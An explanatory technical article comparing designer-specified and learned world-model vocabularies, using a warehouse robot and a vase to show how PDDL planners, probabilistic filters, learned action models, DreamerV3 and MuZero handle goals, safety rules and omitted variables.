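# Fixed and learned world-model vocabularies in agent design, and what each means for safety

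## World models, their vocabularies and who chooses them

An agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot that can operate software. It receives observations (camera pictures, for example) and chooses actions (closing a gripper). A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the world will change, given the agent's actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, ideally in enough detail to predict what comes next. A planner compares possible actions by their predicted results, and a specification defines the goal the planner must reach or the rule it must follow.

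Every world model describes the world in a set of variables, which is called its vocabulary here and its "ontology" in much of the literature. In a fixed vocabulary, designers choose the variables and give each one a meaning, such as "the door is open" or "the angle of the arm in degrees". In a learned vocabulary, the agent acquires the variables from data, often as a list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. The difference matters for safety because goals and rules also have to be expressed in some vocabulary, and a rule about a door is of little use to a planner if nothing in its model stands for the door.

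Researchers use "world model" loosely. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, separates explicit world models, which a program can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, where the predictive knowledge is inside a larger network with no separate function to call. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), papers can report strong progress under one meaning of the term but not be comparable with papers that use another. For planning, the relevant meaning is the narrow one the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave on a podcast: something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

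### A robot in a warehouse

For example, a robot fetches a box in a warehouse with ten rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 10, and a door between rooms 5 and 6. The engineers give the world model three variables: the robot's room (10 values), the box's location, which is either one of the rooms or the gripper (11 values), and whether the door is open or shut (2 values). A state has one value for each variable, so there are 10 × 11 × 2 = 220 states. There is also a vase in room 4, but the model has no variable for it.

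The robot has six actions: move left, move right, pick up, put down, open the door, shut the door. The rule that connects states and actions is the model's dynamics, and in its general form it is a transition model:

p(next state | state, action)

This is the probability that the world will be in a particular next state if the agent takes this action in this state. Suppose the gripper slips one time in twenty. When robot and box are both in room 7, the action "pick up" then leads to the state where the box is in the gripper with probability 0.95, and to no change with probability 0.05. The other 218 states have probability zero. Oh gives the same expression as the definition of an environment's dynamics in a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The formula does not include past states or actions, so anything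 in the robot's history that still matters must be part of the current state.

The planner applies the transition model repeatedly to produce a rollout, an imagined sequence of states. Suppose the robot is in room 3, the box is in room 7, and the door is shut. The goal is "the box is in room 2", which holds in 20 of the 220 states. The shortest plan takes 12 actions: two moves right, open the door, two more moves right, pick up, five moves left, put down. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 2.2 billion 12-step sequences, but they can only visit the same 220 states, so a planner can search the states and ignore most of the sequences.

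On this trip the robot passes the vase twice. If it knocks the vase over, the model's state is the same before and after the accident. Each of the model's 220 states covers both an intact vase and a broken one, which the vase's owner would want to distinguish. Adding a fourth variable, "vase intact or broken", would separate the two cases and double the number of states to 440.

The robot also never receives the state directly. It gets pictures, and from room 3 it cannot see into room 7. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats this as the normal case. In its account, the true state is hidden and each observation reveals part of it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and revises it as observations arrive. If the robot has looked through rooms 1 to 3 and found no box, the box could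 be in any of the other seven rooms and the door could be open or shut, which leaves 14 possible states.

### Four parts that can each be fixed or learned

In practice, designers decide separately whether to fix or learn the list of variables, the grounding of those variables, the dynamics, and the terms in which the goal is written.

Grounding is the procedure that sets a variable's value from sensor data (called a labelling function in formal methods). The same door variable could get its value from a contact switch on the frame and a line of code, or from a neural network trained on photographs of open and shut doors. *Design Time and Offline Computation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, shows why this link to the world is needed: a computer can reason about "state 57", but the state is a meaningless number unless something specifies what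 holds in it.

The same choice applies to the dynamics. An engineer can take a slip rate of 0.05 from the gripper's data sheet, or a program can estimate the rate by counting the failures in a thousand logged attempts. The goal can be written in the model's own variables, as in "the box is in room 2". The agent would contain no formula about boxes if the engineers instead gave it a reward, a number computed outside the model, for each successful delivery and let it learn to predict that reward.

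*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes a system with four separate parts: a fixed set of concepts, a trained encoder that recognises those concepts in an image, a set of transition rules, and a goal formula. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences such as "at some point the box is in room 2, and the door is shut at the end". The encoder processes only the first image of an episode. The system then plans entirely over imagined symbolic states, so a mistake in reading that image stays in the plan. But because the parts are separate, users can change the dynamics by replacing the transition rules, or change the task by replacing the formula, and keep the trained encoder.

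They can do so only while the set of concepts stays the same, because the other parts depend on it. The rules and the formula consist of statements about those concepts, and the encoder learned to recognise only them. The textbook gives a more everyday example. If a robot represents only "obstacles" and its designers later want it to tell people from chairs and coffee mugs, it needs different data about the world. Such a vocabulary change can also leave an old goal undefined.

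Four parts with two settings each would give sixteen designs, but several make no sense. For example, nobody can write dynamics by hand for variables that training has not yet produced.

### Five designs on the range

Most working systems fall near one of five points. The table lists who or what supplies each part.

| Design | Variables | Grounding | Dynamics | Goal stated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
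| Hand-written planning domain | Designers | Designers or a trained classifier | Designers | The designers' variables |
| Fixed variables, learned dynamics | Designers | Designers or a trained classifier | Training | The designers' variables |
| Learned predicates | Training | Training | Training | Predicates, some often from designers |
| Program code written by a model | A language model | Varies | A language model | A test in the code |
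| Latent vector | Training | Training | Training | Usually a reward |

A hand-written planning domain is a text file, commonly in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), that lists the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, "pick up" requires the robot and the box to be in the same room. After the action, the box is in the gripper and no longer in the room.

Robotics has the clearest examples of designs that keep fixed variables but learn the dynamics. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes models whose states consist of physical quantities such as positions, velocities, masses and friction coefficients. Engineers typically reconstruct the scene in 3D, replay real robot motions in a simulator, and adjust the parameters until the simulation matches the recording. They use the data to estimate how large the friction is, but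 they have already decided that the model should include a variable for it.

A predicate is a true-or-false statement about objects, such as "the robot holds the box". Zhang and colleagues describe models in which a neural network determines from camera images whether each predicate is true, and the model predicts the results of actions from their preconditions and effects, much as in PDDL. People may still choose the predicates in such a system. If the system chooses them itself, the vocabulary is learned, but it still consists of separate claims about objects. A learned predicate might amount to "the box is within reach", or it might be true in exactly the situations where some skill succeeds and correspond to no English phrase.

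In the fourth design, a language model writes the world model as a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) sorts text-based world models from flexible to formal: free prose, structured records (including PDDL-style predicates), and executable code. Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, identifies a bottleneck in hand-built physics engines, which need a human author for every new environment. Having a language model write the code removes that bottleneck. The variables tend to have sensible names because language models learned to program from human code, but a variable named door_open may not do what its name suggests.

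The latent state is at the far end. It is a learned vector that summarises past observations, and its coordinates have no assigned meaning. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) compressed each frame of a racing game into 32 numbers. In a warehouse version, the door might affect all 32 numbers slightly, and no single number would represent it. What the vector encodes depends on the training objective.

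Some systems fit the table badly. Video predictors such as Genie and Cosmos, which *Representation World Model* (2026) sets beside the latent models, predict images directly. A pixel has a fixed meaning, the colour at one point of a picture, but hardly anyone wants to write a safety rule about that. Agents built on language models are a more important exception. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that these agents hold facts about the world implicitly in the network's weights, represent the effects of tools as natural-language descriptions, and largely lack a causal model. It also names an explicit form that designers could add for each of these, such as a PDDL specification for tools. Much of the vocabulary of today's most widely used agents is therefore neither designed nor laid out as a state vector.

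### From SHRDLU to learned models

In 1943, before AI was a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers took up the idea and wrote such models by hand. The best known was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) presents it as a system that discusses toy objects in English and moves them about. Its world model was a database of facts such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), together with procedures for changing them, and *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) already called the symbols the "vocabulary" of a cognitive model. Users could extend this vocabulary. When told that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU built one. But the blocks existed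 only as a simulation on a television screen, so the program never had to work out from a camera whether B1 supported anything. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose slogan was "the world is its own best model", had given up on them by the late 1980s.

Other researchers kept the world model but had the agent learn it instead of writing it by hand. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined acting, learning a model and planning with it in one loop, and deep neural networks later made this workable from raw images. In their 2018 experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a driving game. They trained one network to compress the frames and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the action,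 then fitted a controller with only 867 parameters. It scored 906 on average, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game; without the predictive network, the average was 632. The controller used the predictive network's internal state as an input but reacted without planning ahead. They also noted that earlier researchers had trained small networks to drive well from hand-engineered inputs such as angles, positions and velocities, so the learned vocabulary saved the work of engineering those inputs. PlaNet introduced planning in latent space in 2019, and the Dreamer agents and MuZero followed. By 2026 LeCun and Li had each founded a company to build world models.

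### What to compare

Four criteria separate the designs. The plainest is capability. *Agentic World Modeling* measures a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables, so a model that predicts accurately but leads to poor decisions scores badly. Readability is whether a person can tell what the model represents as true and what it predicts. Latent states take little compute to roll forward, but *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) says they are harder to audit, since the vector may hold only what the training objective needed and omit the geometric or physical variables a person would use to judge a prediction.

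Transfer of specifications concerns whether a goal or rule, once written, still applies with the same meaning when the building, the task or the model changes. Containment is the idea of limiting what an agent can do by limiting what its model can describe. The warehouse planner has no variable for its own off switch, so it cannot set out to protect the switch, at least not as an off switch.

An agent whose world model has no variable for the vase cannot set out to protect it. Learning the variables does not by itself solve this, because a learned state keeps the information that its training rewards. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose the safe action. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering boxes may learn a state that is excellent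 for that task but does not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

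## How models built from designer-specified variables work

When designers choose the variables, the whole world model can be a short text file that lists the actions, each with its preconditions and the few things it changes. This format goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for Shakey, one of the first robots built with AI. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, compares this format with a table that lists every state and where each action leads from it. The table is usually too large, it hides regularities, and adding a feature such as the robot's power level changes every row.

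### A planning domain written out

PDDL, the standard language today, splits the description into two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain. The domain file defines the types of objects, the predicates and the actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the warehouse robot, four predicates can change: robot-in (some room), box-in (some room), holding-box and door-open. The files also need a few permanent facts, such as which rooms are neighbours and that rooms 5 and 6 are beside the door. Two of the actions look like this:

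```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (box-in ?r))
  :effect       (and (holding-box) (not (box-in ?r))))

(:action open-door
  :parameters   (?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (beside-door ?r))
  :effect       (door-open))
```

The placeholder ?r can stand for any room, so one entry covers all ten. Moving takes two entries, because going between rooms 5 and 6 has an extra precondition, door-open.

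A state is the list of facts that are currently true, and anything missing from the list counts as false (the closed-world assumption). The trip begins with robot-in room3 and box-in room7. The door is shut simply because door-open is not on the list. An action edits the list, by a rule that Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, gives in essentially this form:

new state = (old state ∪ added facts) \ deleted facts

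Just before the robot picks up the box, the list is robot-in room7, box-in room7, door-open. Picking up the box adds holding-box and deletes box-in room7. The other two facts stay because the action's effects don't include them. The complete plan for the goal box-in room2 is as follows.

| Step | Action | Robot | Box | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | room 3 | room 7 | shut |
| 1 | move right | room 4 | room 7 | shut |
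| 2 | move right | room 5 | room 7 | shut |
| 3 | open door | room 5 | room 7 | open |
| 4 | move right | room 6 | room 7 | open |
| 5 | move right | room 7 | room 7 | open |
| 6 | pick up | room 7 | gripper | open |
| 7 | move left | room 6 | gripper | open |
| 8 | move left | room 5 | gripper | open |
| 9 | move left | room 4 | gripper | open |
| 10 | move left | room 3 | gripper | open |
| 11 | move left | room 2 | gripper | open |
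| 12 | put down | room 2 | room 2 | open |

To find this plan, a simple planner starts from the initial state and applies every action whose preconditions hold. In room 3 only the two moves qualify, which gives two new states. The planner does the same from each of those, discards any state it has already reached, and stops at the first state that contains the goal fact. Larger tasks need a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal, so the planner can try promising states first. Corrêa and colleagues built a benchmark that includes block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The best classical planner they tested solved 234 of the 360 tasks, with a limit of half an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each.

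Goals can also include other conditions on the trip. If the door must be shut at the end, the plan grows to 13 actions, because the robot has to shut it from room 5 on the way back. The textbook also describes maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way and are often used for safety. The goal "the robot is never in room 4" would keep the robot away from the vase there, but because the rooms are in a row, it would also make delivering the box impossible.

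### Adding probabilities

The file above treats "pick up" as certain to work, although the gripper slips one time in twenty. A factored Markov decision process keeps the named variables and gives each one its own probability rule:

p(next state | state, action) = p(robot′ | robot, door, action) × p(box′ | robot, box, action) × p(door′ | robot, door, action)

The primes mark values after the action. When the robot and the box are both in room 7, "pick up" puts the box in the gripper and changes nothing else with probability 1 × 0.95 × 1. A single table for the warehouse would need 220 × 6 × 220 = 290,400 probabilities. The three smaller tables need 1,200, 7,260 and 240, or 8,700 in total, because each rule leaves out variables that don't affect it. The product is valid only if chance affects each variable separately. If a dropped box sometimes knocked the door shut, the designers would have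 to let the door's rule depend on what had just happened to the box.

When outcomes are uncertain, the planner computes a policy, which assigns an action to every state, because a robot that blindly follows the 12 steps fails one time in twenty. Under a sensible policy, the robot tries "pick up" again after a slip.

Suppose the designers add a yes-or-no variable for the corridor light, which depends only on its old value and the action. The description grows by 24 probabilities, but the number of states doubles, as it did with the vase variable. Since n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations, adding twenty would turn the warehouse's 220 states into about 231 million. Good planners never visit most of these states, but the growth still gives designers a reason to leave variables out.

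### Estimating a value the robot cannot see

So far the planner has known the state exactly. Control engineers usually assume that it does not, and run an estimator alongside the controller. The general method is the Bayes filter, which alternates between predicting the effect of an action and correcting the prediction with a sensor reading:

predicted belief(x′) = Σₓ p(x′ | x, action) × belief(x)

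new belief(x′) = η × p(reading | x′) × predicted belief(x′)

Here η is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The University of Chicago course page *Robot State Estimation* gives the example of a robot facing a door that is equally likely to be open or shut. Its camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. The robot waits and the camera reports "open". The two products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing the first by their sum raises the belief that the door is open to 0.75. The robot then pushes, which opens a shut door 80% of the time, so the predicted probability that the door is open becomes 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A second "open" reading raises it to about 0.98.

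The Kalman filter does the same for continuous quantities, representing the belief as a bell curve. Suppose the wheel counts put the robot 12.0 metres along the corridor, give or take 0.4 metres (one standard deviation), and a laser reads 12.5, give or take 0.3. The filter moves its estimate towards the laser reading by the fraction 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.64. That gives 12.32 metres with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is smaller than that of either source. The filter can also estimate speed from a series of positions, without a speed sensor, because the designers wrote down how speed and position are related.

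Because the designers named the variable, an engineer knows that 0.98 is the estimated probability that the door is open, and can test it. When the filter reports 98%, the door should be open about 98% of the time. The filter will pass that test only if the sensor probabilities are right and the state includes whatever else affects the readings. If tape covers the lens, ten wrong readings have one cause, but the filter treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence and becomes far too confident. According to Cornell's lecture slides *Motion models*, designers often accept such gaps to save computation, and the filters are surprisingly robust in practice.

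### Learned error under a fixed predicate

Grounding determines whether a predicate such as door-open is true right now, which the PDDL file can't do. Designers increasingly use a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, for this step. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by keeping the predicates fixed and turning each one into a yes-or-no question for the model, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl. A classical planner then used the answers. For comparison, the same vision-language models also chose actions directly.

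In a block-stacking world, the grounded planner solved 46% of tasks and the direct method solved 9%. In a simulated household, the planner solved only 5% and the direct method solved 34%. An episode could require up to 120 answers from the model, and one wrong answer could corrupt the state and ruin the task. Even if each answer were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 120 would be right in only 30% of episodes. In the household, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on predicates such as "open" and "reachable". When a model wrongly reported that a precondition was unmet, the planner reached a dead end, and when it wrongly reported that one was met, the robot kept attempting an impossible action. The planner's household success rate was low even though the system checked the scene again after every action and replanned if the expected effect was missing.

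Better perception helps a great deal, but perception can remain the weak point. *UniPlan* (2026), a planner for mobile robots, fails in only about 16% of cases. The largest share of these failures, 7.49% of all cases, occurs when a vision-language model identifies the right objects but gets their states wrong.

Designers can decide what door-open should mean, but if a trained network sets its value, the training data determines when the system treats the door as open. A network trained on few glass doors may classify a shut one as open, and the planner will then plan as if it were open. A contact switch can also fail, but an engineer can list most of the ways that happens.

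### What an action does not mention

The entry for "pick up" does not mention the door, so an open door stays open. This follows from the frame assumption that anything an action's effects leave out stays the same. Without it, designers would have to write a separate statement for nearly every pair of an action and a fact, or close to 15,000 statements for 30 actions and 500 facts. Lecture slides from TU Wien (2024) call the need for so many statements the frame problem.

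The assumption is convenient, but it rules out many possible events. The textbook's delivery robot has coffee until it delivers the coffee, which excludes dropping it, drinking it and having it stolen. In the warehouse, suppose a worker shuts the door while the robot is in room 7. The model still contains door-open, so step 8 of the plan takes the robot into the shut door. A system that checks preconditions against fresh sensor data before each step would detect the shut door and replan with another "open door" action. *PLanAR* (2026), a system for robot arms, combines a predefined PDDL domain with checks after every step, and retries or replans when a check fails.

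The robot's own actions can also break the assumption through their indirect effects, which is called the ramification problem. In the slides' example, moving a car also moves its passengers, its engine and every speck of dust inside it. If the warehouse model tracked the shipping label separately from the box, it would still place the label in room 7 after the box had gone. Designers can fix this by computing the label's position from the box's. The qualification problem concerns preconditions that nobody listed, such as the gripper having power. Checks and repairs of this kind work on variables the model has, so they would miss a broken vase if no variable represented the vase's condition.

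### Keeping the variables and learning the dynamics

Writing the preconditions and effects is laborious, and logged experience can replace much of that work. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents an algorithm called SAM learning that takes the predicates as given and learns the rest. It starts with every possible fact as a precondition of every action, and with no effects. Then it goes through the log. If the robot carried out an action while some fact was false, that fact is not a precondition, and the algorithm removes it. If a fact became true during the action, it is an effect, and the algorithm adds it.

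Suppose the log contains one successful "pick up", with the door open. The learned entry then has door-open as a precondition, because nothing has ruled it out. Until a log includes the robot picking up a box with the door shut, the planner will find no plan that requires doing so, although the real robot could do it. Juba and colleagues prove that every plan made with the learned model works in the real domain. However, some solvable problems have no plan in the model.

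They also bound how much data is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × N + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of logged trips, and N is the number of ways to attach the predicates to the actions' parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model then fails on at most a fraction ε of problems like those in the log. For a small delivery domain with N = 6, setting both ε and δ to 5% gives m = 324. In experiments on twelve competition domains, at most two trips were enough to recover the real model.

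The proof assumes that actions are deterministic, that the agent observes every fact correctly, and that preconditions and effects are plain lists. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) relaxes the last assumption to allow actions whose effects depend on the state. The slipping gripper violates the first. From a log with both successes and slips, SAM learning would still conclude that "pick up" always works, and plans that were supposedly proven to work would fail one time in twenty. A vision-language model that misreads predicates violates the assumption that observations are correct.

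For uncertain or continuous dynamics, the guarantee is statistical at best. If 50 of 1,000 logged attempts were slips, the slip rate is between roughly 3.6% and 6.4% with 95% confidence for boxes and floors like those in the log, but it may be different for a heavier box. The vocabulary stays the same in every version, so the goal "box-in room2" is as well defined after training as before, and when a prediction is wrong, an engineer can see which named variable was wrong.

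### Hand-written models in use

A planner with engineer-specified variables has scheduled the daily activities of NASA's Mars rover Perseverance since October 2023. It uses its own plan format, not PDDL. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists the variables the planner tracks, including battery charge, data volume, whether the rover is awake, and whether each activity has started, finished or failed. A separate estimator supplies the battery charge. The planner projects these variables over the day and places activities one at a time where they break no limit, without revisiting earlier choices. It can therefore miss a feasible schedule, but a run takes six seconds on average on a 133 MHz processor.

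The rover's activities on Mars run long or end early, and temperatures differ from the forecast, so the planner revises its schedule about 16 times a day. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over 700 Martian days. In the first year the team logged five anomalies that involved flaws in the planner's software, two of which resulted in a lost activity. To avoid relying on the model alone, engineers barred the planner from changing the communication windows and put independent fault monitors beneath it. Testing was difficult even with readable variables. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a test campaign that began two years before deployment because small differences in timing or temperature could lead to very different schedules.

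Other designers use hand-written domains to check plans that a language model proposes. Language models have become good at planning. In the benchmark by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, 11 more than the best classical planner, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name. But it can also return an invalid plan, so Corrêa and colleagues checked each plan with VAL, the standard PDDL validator. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how VAL checks each action's preconditions in turn, then the goal, and identifies the first action that fails. If a language model's plan left out opening the warehouse door, VAL would identify the move from room 5 to room 6 as the first failed action.

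*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that operate software, for example to handle airline bookings. Each tool has preconditions and guaranteed results, much like a PDDL action, and further rules constrain the order of calls. Before cancelling a reservation, for example, an agent must check that none of the reservation's flights has been flown. A language model drafts these conditions from the company's policy, and people correct them clause by clause. A verifier then checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool, and a monitor blocks calls that would break a rule during execution. On 207 tasks with four language models, no agent broke a written rule, while the best alternative method reached 93% compliance. Agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternatives. If a tool returns something its description excludes,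 the system aborts the task, because the plan's verification depended on that description.

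## How agents learn their own state representation

When an agent learns its own variables, the designers choose a network and a loss, the number that training minimizes, instead of writing a list of variables like robot-in, box-in and door-open. The variables are whatever the network ends up using to reduce the loss, so choosing the loss is the closest designers come to choosing a vocabulary. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, orders world models by how much information their training makes them keep, from models that must reproduce every pixel to models that keep only what affects the reward. Kim argues that more information does not automatically make a state better, because that depends on what the agent needs the state for.

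All these models have an encoder, a network that turns observations into a latent state. To compare the losses, take two situations in the warehouse that differ only in whether the vase in front of the robot's camera is intact or broken. In both, the robot is in room 4 carrying the box. A planner can take the difference into account only if the encoder gives the two situations different latent states.

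### Redrawing the camera image

One approach is to train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the image from the latent state. PlaNet did this with a design called the recurrent state-space model. The Dreamer agents extended this design and, according to *TaskSense* (2026), kept image reconstruction as their main training signal.

The training data are recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, set out the parts of DreamerV3, which process each time step as follows:

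1. A recurrent network computes a memory, h, from the previous state and action.
2. A dynamics predictor uses h to guess the second half of the state, z, without the new image.
3. The encoder processes the new image, and another network computes z from the result and h.
4. From the full state s = (h, z), the decoder redraws the image, and two smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

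The loss adds up four terms over all time steps:

loss = reconstruction + prediction + 1 × dynamics + 0.1 × representation

reconstruction = −log p(image | s)

prediction = −log p(reward | s) − log p(continue | s)

dynamics = max(1, KL(fixed q ‖ p))

representation = max(1, KL(q ‖ fixed p))

Here p is the guess about z from step 2, q is the encoding from step 3, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. "Fixed" means training does not adjust that side. The dynamics term moves the guess towards the encoding of the image. The representation term, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoding towards the guess, which makes the encoding easier to predict.

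The agent then learns its policy inside the model. Starting from a state in a recorded trip, the dynamics predictor generates a rollout, with the policy choosing the actions and no images involved. A network called the critic learns to predict the return R from each state:

R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) × [(1 − λ) v(t+1) + λ R(t+1)]

The reward is r, the factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and c is the predicted chance that the episode continues. The setting λ determines how much the estimate relies on further imagined rewards and how much on the critic's forecast, v. The policy trains only on imagined trips, learning to choose actions with higher returns. If the latent state omits the vase, no imagined trip can include breaking it.

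Whether the learned state records that the vase is broken depends largely on how much the breakage changes the image. Suppose the image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and breaking the vase changes 12 of them by 0.5. If half the recordings show a broken vase and the state ignores the difference, the decoder minimizes squared error by drawing the average of the broken and intact versions. This is off by 0.25 on each of the 12 pixels, for a total error of 12 × 0.25² = 0.75. If the decoder gets the lighting slightly wrong, so that the other 4,084 pixels are each off by 0.02, the error is larger, at 4,084 × 0.02² ≈ 1.6. A network with enough capacity can get both right, but a smaller one reduces its error more by modelling the lighting. If only one recording in a hundred shows a broken vase, ignoring it adds only about 0.03 to the average error.

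The robot also has to remember the vase after leaving room 4, and the loss encourages this even less. When the robot returns, the new image shows the vase, so the decoder can redraw it without any memory. Forgetting can raise the loss only by making the dynamics predictor less accurate. If the predictor assigns even odds to the vase being broken or intact, this adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the two KL terms have no effect below 1 nat. So if nothing else in the frame is surprising, remembering that the vase was broken doesn't lower the loss.

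Morihira and colleagues tested the pixel problem directly. They took five simulated control tasks and shrank the objects that mattered, in one case a ball to a twelfth of its size. Their agent keeps the rest of DreamerV3 but replaces the reconstruction term with

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where C holds the correlations between the encoded image and a projection of the latent state. The first sum makes each coordinate of the projection match its counterpart in the encoded image, and the second discourages different coordinates from repeating each other. This agent did substantially better than DreamerV3 on the shrunken tasks and about equally well on 20 standard ones. However, the reward in these tasks depends on the tiny object, and the agent still learns to predict the reward. The result says little about a small object that no reward depends on, such as the vase.

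### Predicting reward and value

A second approach drops the image altogether and trains the model to be right about rewards. The theory behind it starts from the value function v_π(s), the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. The Bellman operator computes a value by looking one step ahead:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

It takes one step from s under the policy, then adds the reward for that step to the discounted value of the state S′ that follows. Applying it over and over to any starting function v gives v_π. If a model's rewards and transitions replace the real ones, the result is the model's own operator, T̃_π. The model is value-equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

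T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

A value-equivalent model only has to match the real environment's Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, so it can be wrong about anything that doesn't change those updates. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. For example, one of the functions equals 1 when a vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, so the model has to predict correctly whether the vase breaks. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies a looser condition, in which the model only has to give every policy in the set its correct value function. The paper proves that if this holds for all policies, an optimal plan in the model is also optimal in the real environment. It also proves that if some part of the state never affects the values, a model can give that part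 any dynamics and still qualify.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and γ is 0.9. From room 4 it needs three more actions (left, left, put down), so its value is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. For any policy that ignores the vase, this value is the same whether the vase is intact or broken. One latent state can therefore represent both situations, and knocking the vase over changes nothing in the model. If a delivery with the vase broken earned only 0.5, the values would be 0.81 with the vase intact and 0.405 with it broken. A correct model would then need to separate the two cases, because a single latent state cannot have both values.

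Anyone who reads the engineers' hand-written model can see that it doesn't include the vase. The learned model may have received thousands of clear pictures of the vase and still discarded information about it during training, an omission that isn't visible from the outside.

MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known agent of this type. One network encodes the current observation into a latent state, a second computes the next latent state and a reward from a latent state and an action, and a third outputs a value and a policy prior, a first guess at good actions. A tree search uses all three to choose a move. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, give the loss for a model that runs K steps ahead:

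loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [CE(π̂ₖ, πₖ) + CE(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + CE(r̂ₖ, rₖ)]

CE is cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction for giving low probability to its target. The symbols with hats are the model's predictions. The targets are the improved policy from the tree search, a value built from the next few real rewards plus an estimate of the rest, and the real reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that there is no reconstruction loss. No term ties the latent state to anything in the world except through reward. The loss does not penalise representing the vase, so a trained network might do so by accident, but designers can't count on that.

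Anand and colleagues tested what information MuZero's latent states contained by training a separate decoder on them, without letting the decoder's training change the states. In a maze game called Chaser, the latent state for the current step contained the character's exact position, but the state predicted five steps ahead no longer did. The score depends on the character's position, so MuZero can lose information that affects its reward. When they added a loss that trained the model to predict its own future latent states, the average score on unseen game levels rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Adding image reconstruction instead raised it to 0.57. Neither addition helped when the reward changed.

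Value equivalence is a property of a perfectly trained model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close MuZero came to it. They trained 80 agents on three small tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. Over short horizons, the models predicted rewards almost perfectly for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors grew with the horizon and were larger for action sequences the agent rarely chose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later.

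Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's policy prior largely prevents its learned model from misleading the search. A search considers unusual actions, but the model is most accurate for familiar ones, and the prior steers the search towards those. When the researchers replaced the prior with equal odds for every action, and the value network with random play inside the model, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. They concluded that MuZero's success may owe less to planning than its design suggests.

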